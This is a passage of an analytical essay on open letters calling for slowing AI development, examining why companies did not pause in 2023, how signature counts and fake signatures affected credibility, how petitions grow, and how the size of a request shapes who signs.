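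If those leaders meant it, they were in an assurance problem, and a credible promise from their rivals would have been enough for them to stop. However, Tegmark gave no names or numbers, so nobody can compare what the leaders told him with what they said in public. A chief executive loses nothing by telling a worried campaigner that he would stop if the others did, and he would have good reason to say so even in a prisoner's dilemma, where he would keep going whatever they did.

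Tegmark's account also matches what his institute already believed. On 31 March, two days after the letter became news, the institute published its opinion that the labs would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. The private conversations may have confirmed this view, or the view may have influenced how Tegmark interpreted them.

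### Why the signers signed

In a three-week survey for a university course, two MIT students asked some of the letter's first signers what they had hoped to achieve (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023, *Why They're Worried*). They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and nearly all the early signers connected with MIT, 143 people in total. Of these, 37 contributed, 21 in conversation and the rest mostly through written forms. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

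Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a research and development firm, doubted that anybody who signed had expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with almost every line of the letter, and another signer had not read all of it. A large majority did not share the fears of an apocalypse expressed in the letter. But all of them thought AI was developing too fast and that a public statement was worth making.

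They signed mostly for reasons other than influencing the companies' decisions. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to alert regulators, who he thought could make a difference where a thousand signatures could not. Others wanted the public to pay attention. Joe Kwon, a researcher, said he would be happy with publicity for the risks and for proposed regulations even if the moratorium failed. A few did have the companies in mind. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, hoped the letter would give cautious companies some cover, and Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, thought a pause unlikely partly because the companies did not trust one another to stop.

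About three quarters of the people contacted did not take part, and the sample contains nobody who refused to sign. The paper has not been peer reviewed. The interviews took place some weeks after the letter, when company heads had begun to reject it, so some signers may have remembered themselves as less hopeful than they had been. Still, the study shows that people could readily support a demand they did not expect anyone to meet. Their thresholds for signing were low because they were not deciding whether to stop anything. A company head who guessed this would have had little reason to take a long list of signatures as a sign that rivals were about to stop.

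### Two explanations for the failure

The first explanation is that each developer expected the others to continue. Tegmark's private conversations and Kuipers's opinion support it, as does Bengio, who signed the letter and knows the field well. Fortune (2023) reported on 18 May that he had described the race as "a vicious circle" that was hard to stop once it had started.

The second is that the companies saw little value in a pause, whether or not their rivals joined. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the question in 2023 was always what one would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compared slowing down to solve their safety problems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk,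 because researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

These explanations can both be true, since a company that sees less benefit in a joint pause needs more confidence that its rivals will join, and smaller doubts about them are enough to stop it. In the earlier assurance table, slowing together was worth 4 to each company and the required confidence was 67%. If the companies had little use for the extra time and slowing together was worth only 3.2, the required confidence would be 91%. At 3, a company would be indifferent even if it was certain that its rivals would slow.

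OpenAI's behaviour is the best evidence for the second explanation. The letter would have allowed rivals to train models as powerful as GPT-4 but no more powerful, so a pause that everyone observed would have kept them from overtaking OpenAI for six months. By Altman's account, OpenAI had no plan to train GPT-5 in that time. It could have promised to hold off if Google did, giving up little, and a company worried mainly about its rivals should have found that attractive. Altman made no such offer, and neither did Pichai, Gates or Schmidt in their reported replies. Perhaps Altman did not believe that anyone could check on Google, or he disliked the precedent. But his stated complaint was about where the pause should fall, not about rivals.

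Amodei's version deserves some suspicion because he gave it three and a half years later, when he was proposing his own slowdown and needed to explain why he had not supported the earlier one. It also addresses only part of the institute's case. In its reply to critics on 31 March 2023, the institute said the central hope was that the racing companies would use the pause to coordinate on how to proceed more safely. It expected wider governance changes to take longer than six months and wanted the pause to build the political will for them. None of this required models that could deceive anyone. Amodei's 2026 plan depends on outside evaluators, common standards and government support, which people could have started building in 2023. He also says a slower pace would give society more time to deliberate, which was equally true then.

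On the other hand, six months was a short time to write a standard, and one written around GPT-4 might not have suited the agents of 2026. Amodei seems right that safety researchers had less to learn from the models available then. The institute also seems right that institutions take years to build and that the work should start before models become dangerous.

The public replies suggest that seeing little value in a pause mattered at least as much as distrust, but Tegmark's private conversations suggest that distrust mattered more. The record can't settle the question, because nobody asked each company in writing whether it would stop if a named list of others did. Refusals would have supported Amodei's explanation, and if all five companies had accepted, the pause would have happened.

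### What the letter changed

Tegmark considered the letter a success because the possible dangers of AI became a mainstream subject. He told the Guardian that many people had been anxious about the speed of AI development but afraid that saying so would make them look like scaremongers. This is a threshold effect, in which a person risks less ridicule by expressing a fear once a Turing Award winner and a thousand others have expressed it in public.

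On 30 May, Fortune (2023) reported that several leading figures who had not signed the pause letter, most notably Altman, had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Signing the statement was a much smaller commitment for a company, since it did not call for anyone to stop anything. But it put the head of OpenAI on record, ten weeks after the date on the pause letter, as believing that AI might be an extinction risk.

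It is uncertain how much of this came from the letter. Millions of people had recently begun using ChatGPT, and GPT-4 was new, which gave politicians and journalists other reasons to worry. The institute pointed to a more direct effect at UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, which had used the letter to press member states to move faster on its AI ethics principles. Reiner told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought the companies had slowed down, though he admitted it was impossible to know whether they would otherwise have rushed even faster.

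In March 2023 Tegmark's institute asked companies to stop first and write safety standards during the pause. By September he was putting the standards first. He told the Guardian, as The Decoder reported, that agreeing on them would "naturally cause the pause", because developers would have to hold back any more powerful model until it met the standards. Companies would no longer have to stop on the same day, but they or their governments would still have to agree on the standards, and somebody would have to enforce them.

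## Signature counts as evidence of how many others have joined

In 2023 outsiders could not check whether any AI company had paused, but they could see how many people had signed the letter calling for a pause. The Future of Life Institute displayed the total beside the text, and did the same with its Statement on Superintelligence in 2025. *Pacing the Frontier*, which came from employees, gave its number of signers in the subtitle. In the threshold model, seeing how many others have already joined can be enough to make more people sign.

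### How a count can bring in the next signer

Suppose an AI researcher fears for her job and will sign only after 500 colleagues have. She can see from a public count when the total passes 500, without having to ask around, which would also be risky.

*Investigating Political Participation and Social Information Using Big Data* (Hale, John and colleagues, 2014) reviews experiments on charitable giving in which people were more likely to contribute to a campaign if they knew that others had, and the effect grew with the number of others. A high count is also a sign that a campaign might succeed, which makes joining more worthwhile. One experiment the paper cites found a possible tipping point for online petitions at a million signatures, far more than any of the three AI letters received.

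The Future of Life Institute wants the Statement on Superintelligence to attract signers and to make the scale of opposition among experts and public figures common knowledge. John Schulman of Thinking Machines gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, which he said "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

A poll is weaker evidence of who else has joined than a public list of signatures. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, polling released with the statement found that about two in three American adults thought nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it was proven safe and controllable. But someone who reads a poll can't tell who else has read it, and the respondents are anonymous. A politician who opens the statement's page can see which former members of Congress have signed, and knows that colleagues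 can see it too.

The newsletter also took the breadth of the signers as a sign that opinions were changing. A list of names can't show that by itself, because some signers may have held the same view for years and only now been asked to sign.

A signature count is useful only to people who care about the group that signed. In 2023 Bill Gates asked which companies could stop, and tens of thousands of signatures from the public don't settle that question. The head of Google, deciding whether to delay a training run, needs to know what OpenAI will do. *Pacing the Frontier* is better evidence, because its signers work for the developers. A copy of its signatory list saved on launch day shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. A Meta employee who worries about standing out at work would look at the 62 and ignore the total of 1,134. Google still can't tell from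 the 533 Anthropic signatures whether Anthropic would postpone a model, since the signers asked the US government for help and promised nothing on their employer's behalf.

The count makes no difference if everyone who is willing signs at once. Suppose letters A and B each have 1,000 possible signers. All of A's would sign even if nobody else had. B's first signer would do the same, but the second needs to see one other signature, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs 999. With a public counter, both letters end up with 1,000 signatures. If the organisers hid the counter and people assumed that nobody else had signed, A would still get 1,000 but B would get one. The totals reached with a public counter therefore can't show whether the counter had any effect.

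### False names on the pause letter

People must also believe the count, and in March 2023 they had good reason to doubt the one on the pause letter. Someone shared the letter on social media before the press embargo ended, and according to the Future of Life Institute's FAQs, people "incorrectly and maliciously" added others' names to the list before the institute was ready to publish.

Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared among the top names on the letter. When Gorrell asked the institute about them for *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, its vice-president, Anthony Aguirre, replied that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. After the embargo lifted, Altman's name reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's appeared at the top of the list. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy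 over 'Fake Signatures'* also names Xi Jinping, China's president, as a listed signatory.

Altman's was the most damaging name to get wrong, because the letter asked for a pause by all key actors and he ran the company with the leading model. A Google executive who believed he had signed would have thought the largest obstacle to a joint pause had gone. After learning the signature was fake, the executive would have had reason to doubt the real ones. Several people working in AI told Gorrell that they "didn't trust any of it". Reporters and organisers ended up vouching for names one at a time. A Reuters journalist confirmed Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, and Max Tegmark vouched for Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

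The institute stopped adding names to the public list at just over 1,100 but kept collecting signatures. It said it had done so because of high demand, and that the people checking names needed to catch up. Anyone waiting to see 5,000 names before signing would now see only about 1,100, however many people had signed.

The signature counts from that week do not agree. In its FAQs of 31 March, the institute claimed that more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors had signed, or over 3,300 people if nobody was both. On 1 April the Asia Business Daily, drawing on the Guardian, reported about 1,800 signatures in total. The press may have counted only the names on display, or someone may have mistaken the number of chief executives for the total.

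The Future of Life Institute now says that it checks every published signature by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review it. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the signer or the signer has publicly declared that they signed. An email check alone proves that somebody controls an address, but not that they are the person named. Of the 1,134 launch-day signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 (24%) were anonymous, so readers have to trust the organisers that these people work where the list says they do. An anonymous signature also can't reassure a colleague who is waiting for a particular friend or manager to sign.

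### Three growth curves

The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) gives the launch figure for the Statement on Superintelligence. By 6.10 on the evening of the launch, the total had passed 15,000, according to a post reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Zvi Mowshowitz recorded an exact count within five days of the launch (*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*). The Center for AI Safety's figure of over 50,000 must come from the last days of October, since the newsletter that gives it also reports OpenAI's restructuring, announced on 28 October. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter gives "over 65,000" in its headline and "almost 65,000" in its text. It dates from about 31 October, since it puts a 21 November deadline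 three weeks away.

Mowshowitz reported the number of signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* the day after its launch, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and Willison (2026) gave another count on 2 August, in *Open letters about AI development*. The latest count comes from the letter's own page. Each share in the table is a percentage of the last count for the same letter.

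| Letter | Date | Signatures | Share of last count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 29 March 2023 | over 1,100 | 3% |
| Pause letter | 3 August 2026 | 31,810 | 100% |
| Statement on Superintelligence | 22 October 2025, at launch | over 800 | 1% |
| Statement on Superintelligence | 22 October 2025, evening | over 15,000 | 21% |
| Statement on Superintelligence | by 27 October 2025 | 32,214 | 45% |
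| Statement on Superintelligence | 28 to 31 October 2025 | over 50,000 | 70% |
| Statement on Superintelligence | about 31 October 2025 | almost 65,000 | 91% |
| Statement on Superintelligence | 26 July 2026 | 71,390 | 100% |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 28 July 2026, launch day | 1,134 | 82% |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 29 July 2026 | 1,224 | 88% |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 2 August 2026 | 1,324 | 96% |
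| *Pacing the Frontier* | 19 September 2026 | 1,386 | 100% |

The first-day share is 82% for *Pacing the Frontier* and about 21% for the Statement on Superintelligence. The pause letter's 3% is too low to be useful because it reflects the frozen list.

The 21% figure is also uncertain. *Over 1,000 Public Figures Sign Petition* (2025) counted 3,193 signatures at noon on 23 October, and Torre News' *'Superintelligent' AI could end humanity* (2025) reported 4,300 that day. The institute had already claimed more than 15,000 by then. If the lower counts were right, the first-day share would be 6% or less, but they may include only the names the institute had checked by then.

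The final total is just as uncertain. The 71,390 includes 5,000 signatures from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō. On launch day, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that Ekō's version had lighter checks and fed into the total. The Future of Life Institute's list of its open letters has shown 134,015 signatures for the same statement since at least June 2026. The larger number may include more of Ekō's signatures, but that is also a guess. The first-day share would be 11% of that larger number.

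The counts show that signing slowed sharply. *Pacing the Frontier* gained 90 names on the day after its launch, about 25 a day over the next four days, and then little more than one a day until mid-September. The Statement on Superintelligence gained around 5,500 a day for nine days and about 24 a day for the following nine months. Its rise from 50,000 to 65,000 in about three days looks too fast for a letter that was losing attention. Perhaps the 5,000 names from Ekō arrived in one batch, or the 50,000 figure was already out of date when the Center for AI Safety printed it.

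### What happens to most petitions

Hale, Margetts and Yasseri (2013), in *Petition Growth and Success Rates*, recorded daily signature totals for 8,326 petitions on the Downing Street website between February 2009 and March 2011. The government promised an official response at 500 signatures, and 534 petitions, or 6%, reached that number. Of those, 230 reached it on the day they opened, half reached it within two days, and 31 took more than 30 days.

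In *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions*, Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2013) collected hourly signature totals for 19,789 petitions on the government's next website from August 2011 to February 2013. Half never got more than one signature. Petitions that had 100,000 signatures after three months had collected an average of 3,000 in their first ten hours.

Their model works hour by hour. If a petition has N signatures, each brings in μ × r new ones on average over the next hour, so the total becomes

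N × (1 + μr).

Here μ measures the appeal of a particular petition. The outreach factor r is the same for every petition on the site and depends only on how long ago the petition opened. If μr were 0.5, 100 signatures would become 150 an hour later. At 0.001, 100,000 signatures would bring in only another 100 in the next hour. Yasseri and colleagues estimated that r falls to 0.1% within ten hours, and that a petition's fate is virtually settled after a day.

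Yasseri and colleagues found no slow start in petition signing, even in hourly data. Threshold theorists usually expect support to build slowly among people with low thresholds, speed up when it reaches critical mass and then level off, so that its growth follows an S-shaped curve. Yasseri and colleagues think signing takes so little effort that many people are ready to do it at once, and that the organiser's main difficulty is reaching them in time. About half the visitors to the site came from Facebook or Twitter, where a post soon drops out of sight.

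Like these petitions, *Pacing the Frontier* gained most of its names at the start and few afterwards. A week after launch, the Statement on Superintelligence was still gaining thousands of names a day, whereas growth on the second UK site generally slowed considerably after a few days. The comparison with either letter is limited because the second UK site published only the name of the person who started a petition, and employees who criticise the AI race under their own names run a greater risk than somebody who signs a petition about road pricing. Thresholds could matter more for these employees.

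Displaying popularity had less effect on the UK site than the threshold model might suggest. In March 2012 the government began to show the six petitions that had gained the most signatures in the past hour. Hale, John and colleagues compared the ten months before the change with the twelve months after it. Total signatures per day did not change significantly, but the most popular petitions gained a larger share. Visitors used the information to choose between petitions. Someone who reaches the Statement on Superintelligence from a news story isn't making that choice, so this effect may not carry over.

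Official targets seem to affect signing. *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019), which covers 10,950 petitions from the 2015 to 2017 parliament, found that the distribution of signatures changed around the government's targets of 10,000 and 100,000. People may lose interest once a petition has succeeded, or campaigners may stop pushing it. *The Message or the Messenger* (2017), a study of an American petition site, found that signers responded to how near a petition was to its target, so a new appeal's chance of success depended on the total. The three AI letters had no such target. No government had promised to do anything at 100,000 signatures, so at no point would one more name visibly matter.

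### A cascade that ended, or publicity that ran out

A signature count that rises fast and then flattens could come from a cascade that stalled or from publicity. In the second case, organisers contact everyone they know, newspapers run the story for a few days, and people who already agree sign when they hear of it, regardless of how many others have signed.

Much of the evidence on the Statement on Superintelligence suggests that people signed because of publicity. The 800 or more people who had signed by its launch could not have been responding to a public counter, because there wasn't one yet. According to an Associated Press story carried in Castanet, *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the surprise signatories, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, were part of an attempt by the organisers to appeal to President Trump's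 movement. Fox, CNBC, CBS, the Guardian and the Washington Post then covered the statement. The institute's newsletter has more than 60,000 subscribers, nearly as many as had signed the statement when the institute reported the total.

A letter without such backing does much worse. Resistbot's *POTUS must care for humanity and halt AI superhuman intelligence development*, a petition on an American site for contacting politicians, had 133 signers in early October 2026 and was asking for help to reach 250. It is much angrier than the institute's statement, and that tone may have put some people off, but it also had no famous names or launch-day coverage.

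Nearly all of the statement's sympathisers also did not sign it. Two in three American adults is more than 170 million people, so even if every signer were American, fewer than one in 2,000 of those who agreed would have signed. Most of the rest probably never saw the page, or agreed without caring enough to fill in a form. The cascade explanation, that they saw the total and were still waiting for a bigger one, is far less likely. The day after the launch, Greg Colbourn wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that campaigners now needed to "mobilise a critical mass of that majority". He advised sharing the petition widely, which would help under either explanation.

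The employees' letter is harder to interpret. Signing it could have put a career at risk, so employees had more reason to wait for one another. But the public counter could have influenced only people who signed after the page went up, which means the 252 who joined after launch day and an unknown number of the 1,134 before them. Any larger cascade would have happened in private, as people heard which colleagues had already agreed. The saved list does not record the order or time of signing.

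There is weak evidence that some employees grew bolder. Between launch day and September, the number of signers who had left a public comment rose from 70 to 100, or 43%, while signatures rose 22%. A comment exposes an employee more than a name on a long list does, so some may have waited until they saw others speak up. Alternatively, they may have needed a few days to think of something to say.

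The count did change what some observers believed. Mowshowitz called it strong evidence that support for his side was stronger than he had thought. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, who was among the first 1,000 to sign the Statement on Superintelligence, wrote that it "finally feels like" people were in the same boat. But that reader signed when there were few signatures to see, and Mowshowitz already agreed with the letter, so neither is an example of someone who signed because the total had grown.

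Hourly signature counts would help identify people who signed because others had. *The Message or the Messenger* models a petition as a mixture of broadcasts, which prompt many people to sign at once, and person-to-person spread. A jump in the hour after a television report, followed by a steady decline, would suggest publicity. If signing sped up as the total grew, with no new coverage, that would suggest a cascade. The dated totals for the AI letters are too far apart in time to show either pattern.

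A record of invitations would be even better evidence of whether a longer list makes people more likely to sign. Suppose organisers invited 1,000 employees when the list had 200 names and another 1,000 similar employees when it had 1,000. If 10% signed each time, the longer list made no difference, but if 20% of the second group signed, it probably did. The number of eligible people also matters, because 533 signers at Anthropic might be nearly everyone there who would ever sign or only a small part of them. Organisers would need to count eligible staff at each company, because the overall total could hide a stall at one of them.

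The organisers could also have shown the counter to a random half of visitors and compared how many signed. The Future of Life Institute accidentally ran a similar test in March 2023, when it froze the public list but kept collecting names. If the list was encouraging people to sign, signing should have slowed during the freeze and recovered when names began to appear again. The institute may still have the times at which people signed, though the fake signatures and fading news coverage would make the result harder to interpret.

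## Small requests, large requests and who signs them

The number of people who sign a letter also depends on what its organisers ask for. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. None of their companies had agreed to the pause proposed that March, and in October 2025 none of the three men signed a call to ban superintelligence.

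### How large a request is

The size of a request depends on what the signer would give up, what the addressee would have to do, and how soon. The pause letter was a large request in the last two respects, since every frontier developer would have had to stop training stronger models immediately. The sacrifice depended on who was signing. Altman would have given up, for six months, the freedom to train a better model than GPT-4, while a law professor and most of the chief executives who signed would have given up nothing.

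A distant deadline makes a request smaller, but people disagree about how distant it is. Mowshowitz pointed out that the loudest opponents of a ban on superintelligence did not expect anyone to build it within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a sensible version of the ban would have hardly any effect during that time. For a company that plans to build superintelligence this decade, the same ban would end its main project.

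People have lower thresholds for signing smaller requests because they have less to lose. An employee who needs 500 colleagues to join her before she demands that her company stop training might need only 20 before she asks the government to study how a slowdown could work.

### What a signature reveals

The drawback is that people who would never agree to the larger request will also sign the small one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a chief executive would join a pause if rivals did. Of the chief executives who would join, 95% would sign a statement that AI could be dangerous, but so would 80% of those who would not join, because they want to look responsible. Seeing the signature then raises the observer's estimate to only 54%.

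Suppose instead that the text is a call to stop training immediately, which 40% of the willing chief executives would sign and 2% of the unwilling ones. A signature on that raises the estimated probability that the signer is willing to 95%. In the assurance problem described earlier, a company needed to be 67% sure that its rival would slow before it slowed too. It would therefore keep racing if its rival signed the mild statement, but slow if its rival signed the call to stop.

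Refusing a small request, by contrast, is stronger evidence of unwillingness than refusing a large one. With the same invented numbers, a chief executive who declines the mild statement has a 20% chance of being willing, while one who declines the call to stop has a 38% chance, because most of the willing are also afraid to go first. If nobody signs a large request, that is therefore fairly weak evidence that nobody would join.

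The small request in *Pacing the Frontier* drew signers with different views, as their comments show. Leo Gao called for slowing the race. His colleague Micah Carroll thought people might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, said "I'm not in favor of stopping", according to Mowshowitz, and a fourth, Dean Ball, said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. The signatures alone show only that all four employees wanted the option to slow down.

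### The four texts

The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It is not addressed to anyone and does not call for a specific action. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said in Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that he kept it to 22 words so that experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies could all sign. A menu of 30 proposals, he said, "dilutes the message".

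More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* when Roose wrote. Besides the three company heads, the signers include the chief technology officer of Microsoft, professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, and Bill Gates, who had rejected the pause. Fortune also noted the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and a former president of Estonia. The signers came from many professions and countries, but the first fifty names on the center's page include no religious leader.

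The Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signers call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. They do not address the statement to anyone in particular, though only governments could impose such a ban.

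Its signers are far more varied. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. It also names the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, the Pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The institute's website dates the release five months after the launch.

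In a debate published as Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Max Tegmark said he had spoken to many of the first signers, and he described their different reasons for signing. Mullen saw loss of control over AI as a threat to national security, Bannon feared that workers would end up living on handouts, and the faith leaders were concerned about human dignity. One sentence covered all of these concerns, but a law would have to choose among them. Proof that people could control the system might satisfy Mullen's concern but would do nothing to address Bannon's.

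| Text | Request | Addressee | Heads of frontier developers | Spread of signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, starting now | All AI labs, and governments if the labs fail to act | None from the leading developers. Heads of smaller labs signed, as did Elon Musk | Mostly scientists and technology executives |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk as a global priority | Nobody named | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis | Many sciences, law, politics and several countries, including China |
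| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | Nobody named | None of Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk or Mark Zuckerberg | Left and right, several faiths, the military, science and entertainment |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Support work on tools for slowing AI development, with no date | US government | Amodei, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Altman did not sign | Employees of frontier AI companies only |

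### Whether company heads avoid large requests

Broadly, the heads of leading developers signed the two small requests but not the two large ones. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* found that nobody notable from Meta, OpenAI or Musk's companies had signed the superintelligence statement at its launch. The essay *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* urged Musk, Hassabis and Amodei in particular to sign, and asked their employees to press them. It called their belief that coordination could never happen "awfully convenient".

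Musk looks like an exception, since he signed the pause letter and not the much milder extinction statement. The pause would have restricted him little, because xAI had no model near GPT-4's level in 2023. By October 2025 he was racing too, and he did not sign the call for a ban. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Musk, Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed a proposal from Hassabis for an international body to set standards for new models. Company heads may care less about how strict a text is in general than about how much it would restrict them. That still doesn't explain why Musk didn't sign the extinction statement, which would not have restricted him at all.

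Meta's leaders refused even the small request in 2023, and Yann LeCun, who led its AI research, had not signed when Roose wrote. CIO Dive found no signers from Amazon or Hugging Face either. Three years later, in a Wall Street Journal article, Zuckerberg opposed leaving superintelligence to a handful of institutions. Semafor reported that he was also surprised the discussion was "so filled with doom". Someone who doubts the danger has no reason to sign a warning about it, even one that commits him to little. But Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

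Altman did not sign *Pacing the Frontier*, although OpenAI endorsed it as a company. His missing signature did not mean that he opposed the request. The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* quotes him saying in an interview released the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". He wanted to do it in a way that would not feel like regulatory capture or collusion among the companies. The organisers meant the letter for employees, so he may have thought that a chief executive's name did not belong on it.

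### Other reasons for signing

The texts differed in more than the size of their requests. According to Roose, the extinction statement went first to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, and from them to several of the major labs, where employees signed. Its organisers were looking for insiders from the start. The pause letter came from critics of the companies, and few people at the leading labs signed it. The Decoder counted three DeepMind researchers among its signers. *Pacing the Frontier* was open only to employees of frontier AI companies.

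Timing also affected who signed. Hinton was still at Google in March 2023 and, by his own account, left in May to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Signing was easier for him after he resigned, though the extinction statement was also milder. That same month, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis met President Joe Biden to discuss regulation, and Altman told the Senate that AI could go "quite wrong". A company head who had just said this in Washington risked little by signing a similar statement.

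*Pacing the Frontier* came out a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, which Altman called the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". That year the US government had also blocked or delayed models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Fortune (2026) suggested this might explain the letter's careful and slightly vague wording. The restrictions may also have made the request easier to support, since companies already restricted one at a time had something to gain from an arrangement that covered everyone.

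Commercial interest may also explain why companies did not sign the calls for a pause or a ban. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that four days before the employees' letter, Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Companies evidently do sign public letters when the content suits them, so they were not absent from the earlier calls because of a general policy against signing.

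Amodei's case is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. The Statement on Superintelligence was still collecting signatures the week he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, after the same alarming incident. He found the small request acceptable but not the large one, and neither time nor the incident changed that. In November 2026 he still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

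Vagueness does much less to separate the texts. All four leave important terms undefined, and the heads of developers signed two of them.

### A ban on something undefined

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called both the ban and superintelligence "nebulous" in his debate with Tegmark. He said a ban needs a law, which in turn needs a definition. He imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and was better than anybody at coding and legal reasoning. He expected it by about 2030, thought it might be quite safe, and feared that most definitions would forbid it.

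Ball also objected to making the ban conditional, even though the condition made the request smaller for most readers. He argued that researchers can't learn whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, he said, only a specially approved group could do that, which would give it a monopoly and perhaps create a "global governmental cartel". He told his critics online that he would have kept quiet if the signers had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he assumed the condition was meant to win over people like Ball.

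The institute's wording supports part of his complaint. On the statement's page, superintelligence significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but in the press release it outperforms them on "most". The system Ball imagines might meet the press release's definition but not the one on the statement's page. Nobody has said which scientists would count towards the consensus or how large a majority they would need. The public's buy-in is just as hard to measure. In the institute's poll, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while Tegmark said that 95% "don't want a race". His figure seems to include everyone except the 5% who supported unregulated development, so it may count people with no opinion.

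Tegmark replied that the vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature", because broad agreement creates the political will and specialists then draft the law. He said Americans agreed that they wanted to ban child pornography before experts worked out the legal definition of a child, and he made the same argument about child labour. The blogger Scott Alexander also defended signing a statement of values first and working out specific plans later. Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to put into practice.

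Tegmark then said that the law need not define superintelligence at all. Instead, companies would have to show independent experts that a powerful system's harms were acceptably small, much as drug makers do before they can sell a medicine. Ball pointed out that this was a licensing system and no longer a ban. Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, had already described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

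Tegmark's reply works if the aim is to show politicians that people on the left and right share a worry, since voters can want a restriction before anybody has drafted it. The reply doesn't help a company that would stop if its rivals did, because the company can't tell whether a rival has broken the ban without knowing what would count as breaking it. Russell's reading might have suited some of the company heads who didn't sign, but they would have had to sign a statement containing the word "prohibition" and trust others to interpret it mildly.

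### Whether small requests lead to larger ones

Campaigners disagree about which kind of request should come first. In arguing for the superintelligence statement, Tegmark assumes that a loose agreement makes a strict one easier to reach later, and the Center for AI Safety describes that statement as building on earlier letters, including its own. Hendrycks called the extinction statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. That statement and the pause letter may both have made it safer for others to admit the same fears. A reader of Mowshowitz's blog who sometimes talks to policymakers wrote that such letters give policymakers cover for a much wider range of actions.

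In the threshold model, a small request helps the next one by raising the number of people expected to join it. Suppose each of 1,000 employees would refuse to work on a dangerous model if she expected 300 colleagues to refuse too, but she expects only 100. Then 600 people sign a mild letter. If she thinks half of the signers would also refuse the work, she expects 300 refusals and joins. If she thinks a fifth would, she expects 120 and doesn't. A bolder letter with only 400 signers could be more useful, because if she thinks four fifths of them would refuse, she expects 320. Organisers who weaken a request to attract signatures may therefore get a longer list that persuades fewer people to take any further action.

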